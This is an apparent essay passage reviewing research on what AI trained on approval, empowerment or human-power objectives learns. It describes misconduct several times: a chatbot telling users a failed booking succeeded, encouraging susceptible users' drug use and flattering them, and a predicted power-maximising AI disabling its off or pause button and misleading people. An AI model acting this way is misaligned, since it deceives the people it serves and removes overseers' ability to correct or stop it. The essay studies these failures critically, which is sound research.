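The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an older version of the worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI with the goal of making us happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI achieves its stated goal in a way its designers never intended. The AI might understand what they meant, but it would still pursue the goal they gave it.

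Developers today mostly train a model by rewarding it for some measurable result, rather than writing down a goal for it to interpret. The danger is that this result differs from what they wanted.

### What chatbots learn from approval

Nobody has built an AI that maximises happiness, but researchers can study chatbots trained to win users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot to get better ratings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

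In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change, so a developer relying on those tests wouldn't have noticed this behaviour.

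The researchers had trouble fixing this. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

That experiment had no real users, and its models are now far behind the best ones. But a milder form of the problem appeared in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for our well-being, treats OpenAI's withdrawals of flattering updates as a sign that such failures are not rare. It argues that optimising narrowly for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

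Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for any that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a thumbs up more often than usual. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

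Sharma and colleagues point out that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. Users may also not notice the flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

A thumbs up shows whether someone liked a reply just after reading it, but happiness is how they feel over days and years. A hedonist can therefore say that these chatbots failed because they made people less happy, and that training them on happiness would have stopped them from encouraging drug use. That is a good answer to these particular failures, but developers would still have to measure happiness. If they used people's ratings of their lives, a chatbot could learn to raise the ratings by persuading people to expect less.

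Better measurement wouldn't prevent the drip, because the drip really would make people happy. The experiments with approval therefore support a more general worry than Briggs's: a system trained to produce a human response may find ways to do so that its designers would reject.

### Measuring influence over the future

Researchers have come closer to building an AI that maximises options. They mostly use a quantity called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next:

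empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

*A* is the agent's next action or series of actions, and *S* is the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is how much we learn about the result, on average, by finding out what the agent did. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. "Max" means that we use the way of choosing actions that makes *I*(*A*; *S*) largest.

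Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with four doors and can try one of them.

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each door leads to a different room | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Two of the doors lead to the same room | log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits |
| A guard takes her to a random room, whichever door she tries | 0 bits |
| All the doors are locked | 0 bits |

With the guard there, she could end up in any of the four rooms, but she has no influence over which. Empowerment therefore measures control, which makes it better than a list of the places where someone might end up. But it ignores how good the rooms are. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment depends only on the number of different results, so it has the same fault as Pattanaik and Xu's rule for counting options. Briggs wanted to weight options by value, so experiments with empowerment test a cruder goal than his.

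In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to increase a simulated person's influence over the future. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game about cooking together. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to work out what the person wanted.

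They also proved that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead, a high level of influence for the person guarantees some success at whatever that person is trying to do. But the proof assumes that the person's possible aims are spread evenly over all states of the world. Real people care about only a tiny fraction of those states, so an assistant could increase their influence over the rest without helping them.

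Myers and colleagues also warned that such an assistant might work against people whose goals limit their other choices. Their example was having a child, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the researchers trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. To find the predictable parts, they used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in a set of training programs.

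Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per programmer | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The result supports Briggs's view that a helper can be useful without knowing what someone wants. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant could only suggest text and the programmers could reject it, as they did with more than 90% of its suggestions.

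### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and the assistant learned to help only the user. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it.

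The researchers generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and recorded how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

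In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's target and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't have helped the user.

The assistant did less damage when it used empowerment than when it used goal inference, and the difference was clear when it could move any box. This gives Briggs some support. But Yang and colleagues suspect that the way they calculated empowerment explains why the assistant rarely froze the bystander. The calculation assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant already allowed for the bystander getting in the way. Its goal gave it no reason to protect the bystander's freedom.

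Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user did worse, and somebody had to decide how much each person's influence should count.

### Maximising everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a goal that covers everyone. It is also closer to Sen's approach, which their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), names as an inspiration. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

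power = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²,

where *p*(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it. Someone who can be sure of getting either tea or coffee has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Suppose someone else can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between two drinks. That person can have a half chance of any of four drinks, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

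The probabilities also allow for human error. People choose badly when they have very many options, so an AI with this goal would limit how many it offers, which avoids some choice overload.

Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power in a way that gives extra weight to those with the least. In the simplest case, where everyone's options are certain, someone with *k* options adds 1/*k* to a total that the AI tries to keep small. Taking away one of a person's last two options raises the total by ½. A gain to one other person who has two options can't make up for that, because that person adds only ½ to begin with. But if two such people each go from two options to five, their part of the total falls by 0.6, which outweighs the rise of ½, so the AI would take away the first person's last choice to bring this about. Under a stricter setting, more people would have to gain, but gains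 to enough people would always outweigh the loss.

In a test of the goal on a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated human from the target. The AI didn't know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Their theoretical predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others would behave, if false beliefs helped them achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, because the AI would do these things only when they increased its measure of human power.

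That defence assumes that the measure is right. If it is wrong, an AI that disables its off button removes people's best protection against the mistake. Briggs's case for options depends on people being able to refuse what a mistaken planner offers, and switching off an AI is the most important such refusal.

Weighting options by value could add another problem if the weights depend on what people value at the time, because a powerful AI could then raise its score by changing their values. For example, it might persuade everyone to care deeply about wallpaper and then offer a billion patterns. People would have more of what they valued, and might be as content as people on a drip. Fixing the weights at today's values would prevent this, but our descendants would then get options chosen to suit our values.

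### From small grids to a powerful AI

These experiments show that a goal can produce harmful behaviour without anyone intending it, but we can infer very little from their percentages about a far more capable system. On their grids, Yang and colleagues made the assistant more capable only by letting it move more boxes or freeze someone, and they measured influence over just three steps. The assistant couldn't persuade people, change laws or alter what anyone wanted.

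The experiments also give mixed evidence on the effects of extra ability. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. But the assistant that maximised empowerment harmed the bystander less often when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. Extra ability may therefore help when the AI can raise its score harmlessly, but do harm when the highest scores require sacrificing something the score doesn't measure, as in the proxy theorems.

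Marklund and colleagues showed that a maximiser may hold on to a means forever. One of the best replies available to Briggs is that people with savings can still decide to spend them. This reply is weaker if an AI can persuade almost anyone, because each year it could talk savers into waiting another year.

### Picking from the best few per cent

Some researchers would rather limit how hard an AI maximises than rely on finding a safe goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares an untrained robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal. The first falls over and lies there, while the second may rearrange the world beyond recognition. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an AI with a fixed goal about outcomes is safe only if its abilities are limited. Maximising happiness and maximising people's options are both goals of this kind,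 so choosing the second does not by itself avoid the danger.

Cross and colleagues recommend choosing at random among high-scoring options, an idea that comes from the quantilizer, a design Taylor introduced in 2016. Suppose an AI considers a million plans of the kind that health officials might ordinarily draw up, and chooses at random from the top 1%, or 10,000 plans. If the plan with the highest happiness score would put the whole population on a drug drip, a maximiser would choose it, but the quantilizer would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Its designers don't need to know which plan is the dangerous one.

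The drawback is that the AI will usually miss the best plan too. Narrowing the choice to the top 0.01% would give better plans on average but raise the chance of the drip to 1 in 100. The method still fails if the AI invents its own plans and the top 1% are all drips.

Heitzig and Potham don't want an AI to maximise human power fully either, because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of it. They would have the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one. With the setting from their 2025 experiment, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores one bit lower. This protects people from small errors in the scores but not from large ones. If a disastrous action mistakenly scored five bits higher than a million equally scored alternatives, the AI would choose it about 97% of the time.

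A quantilizer choosing from the top 1% would pick that action only once in 10,000 decisions on average, however high the action's mistaken score. But a powerful AI would make many decisions, and after 10,000 of them it would have a 63% chance of having picked the disastrous action at least once.
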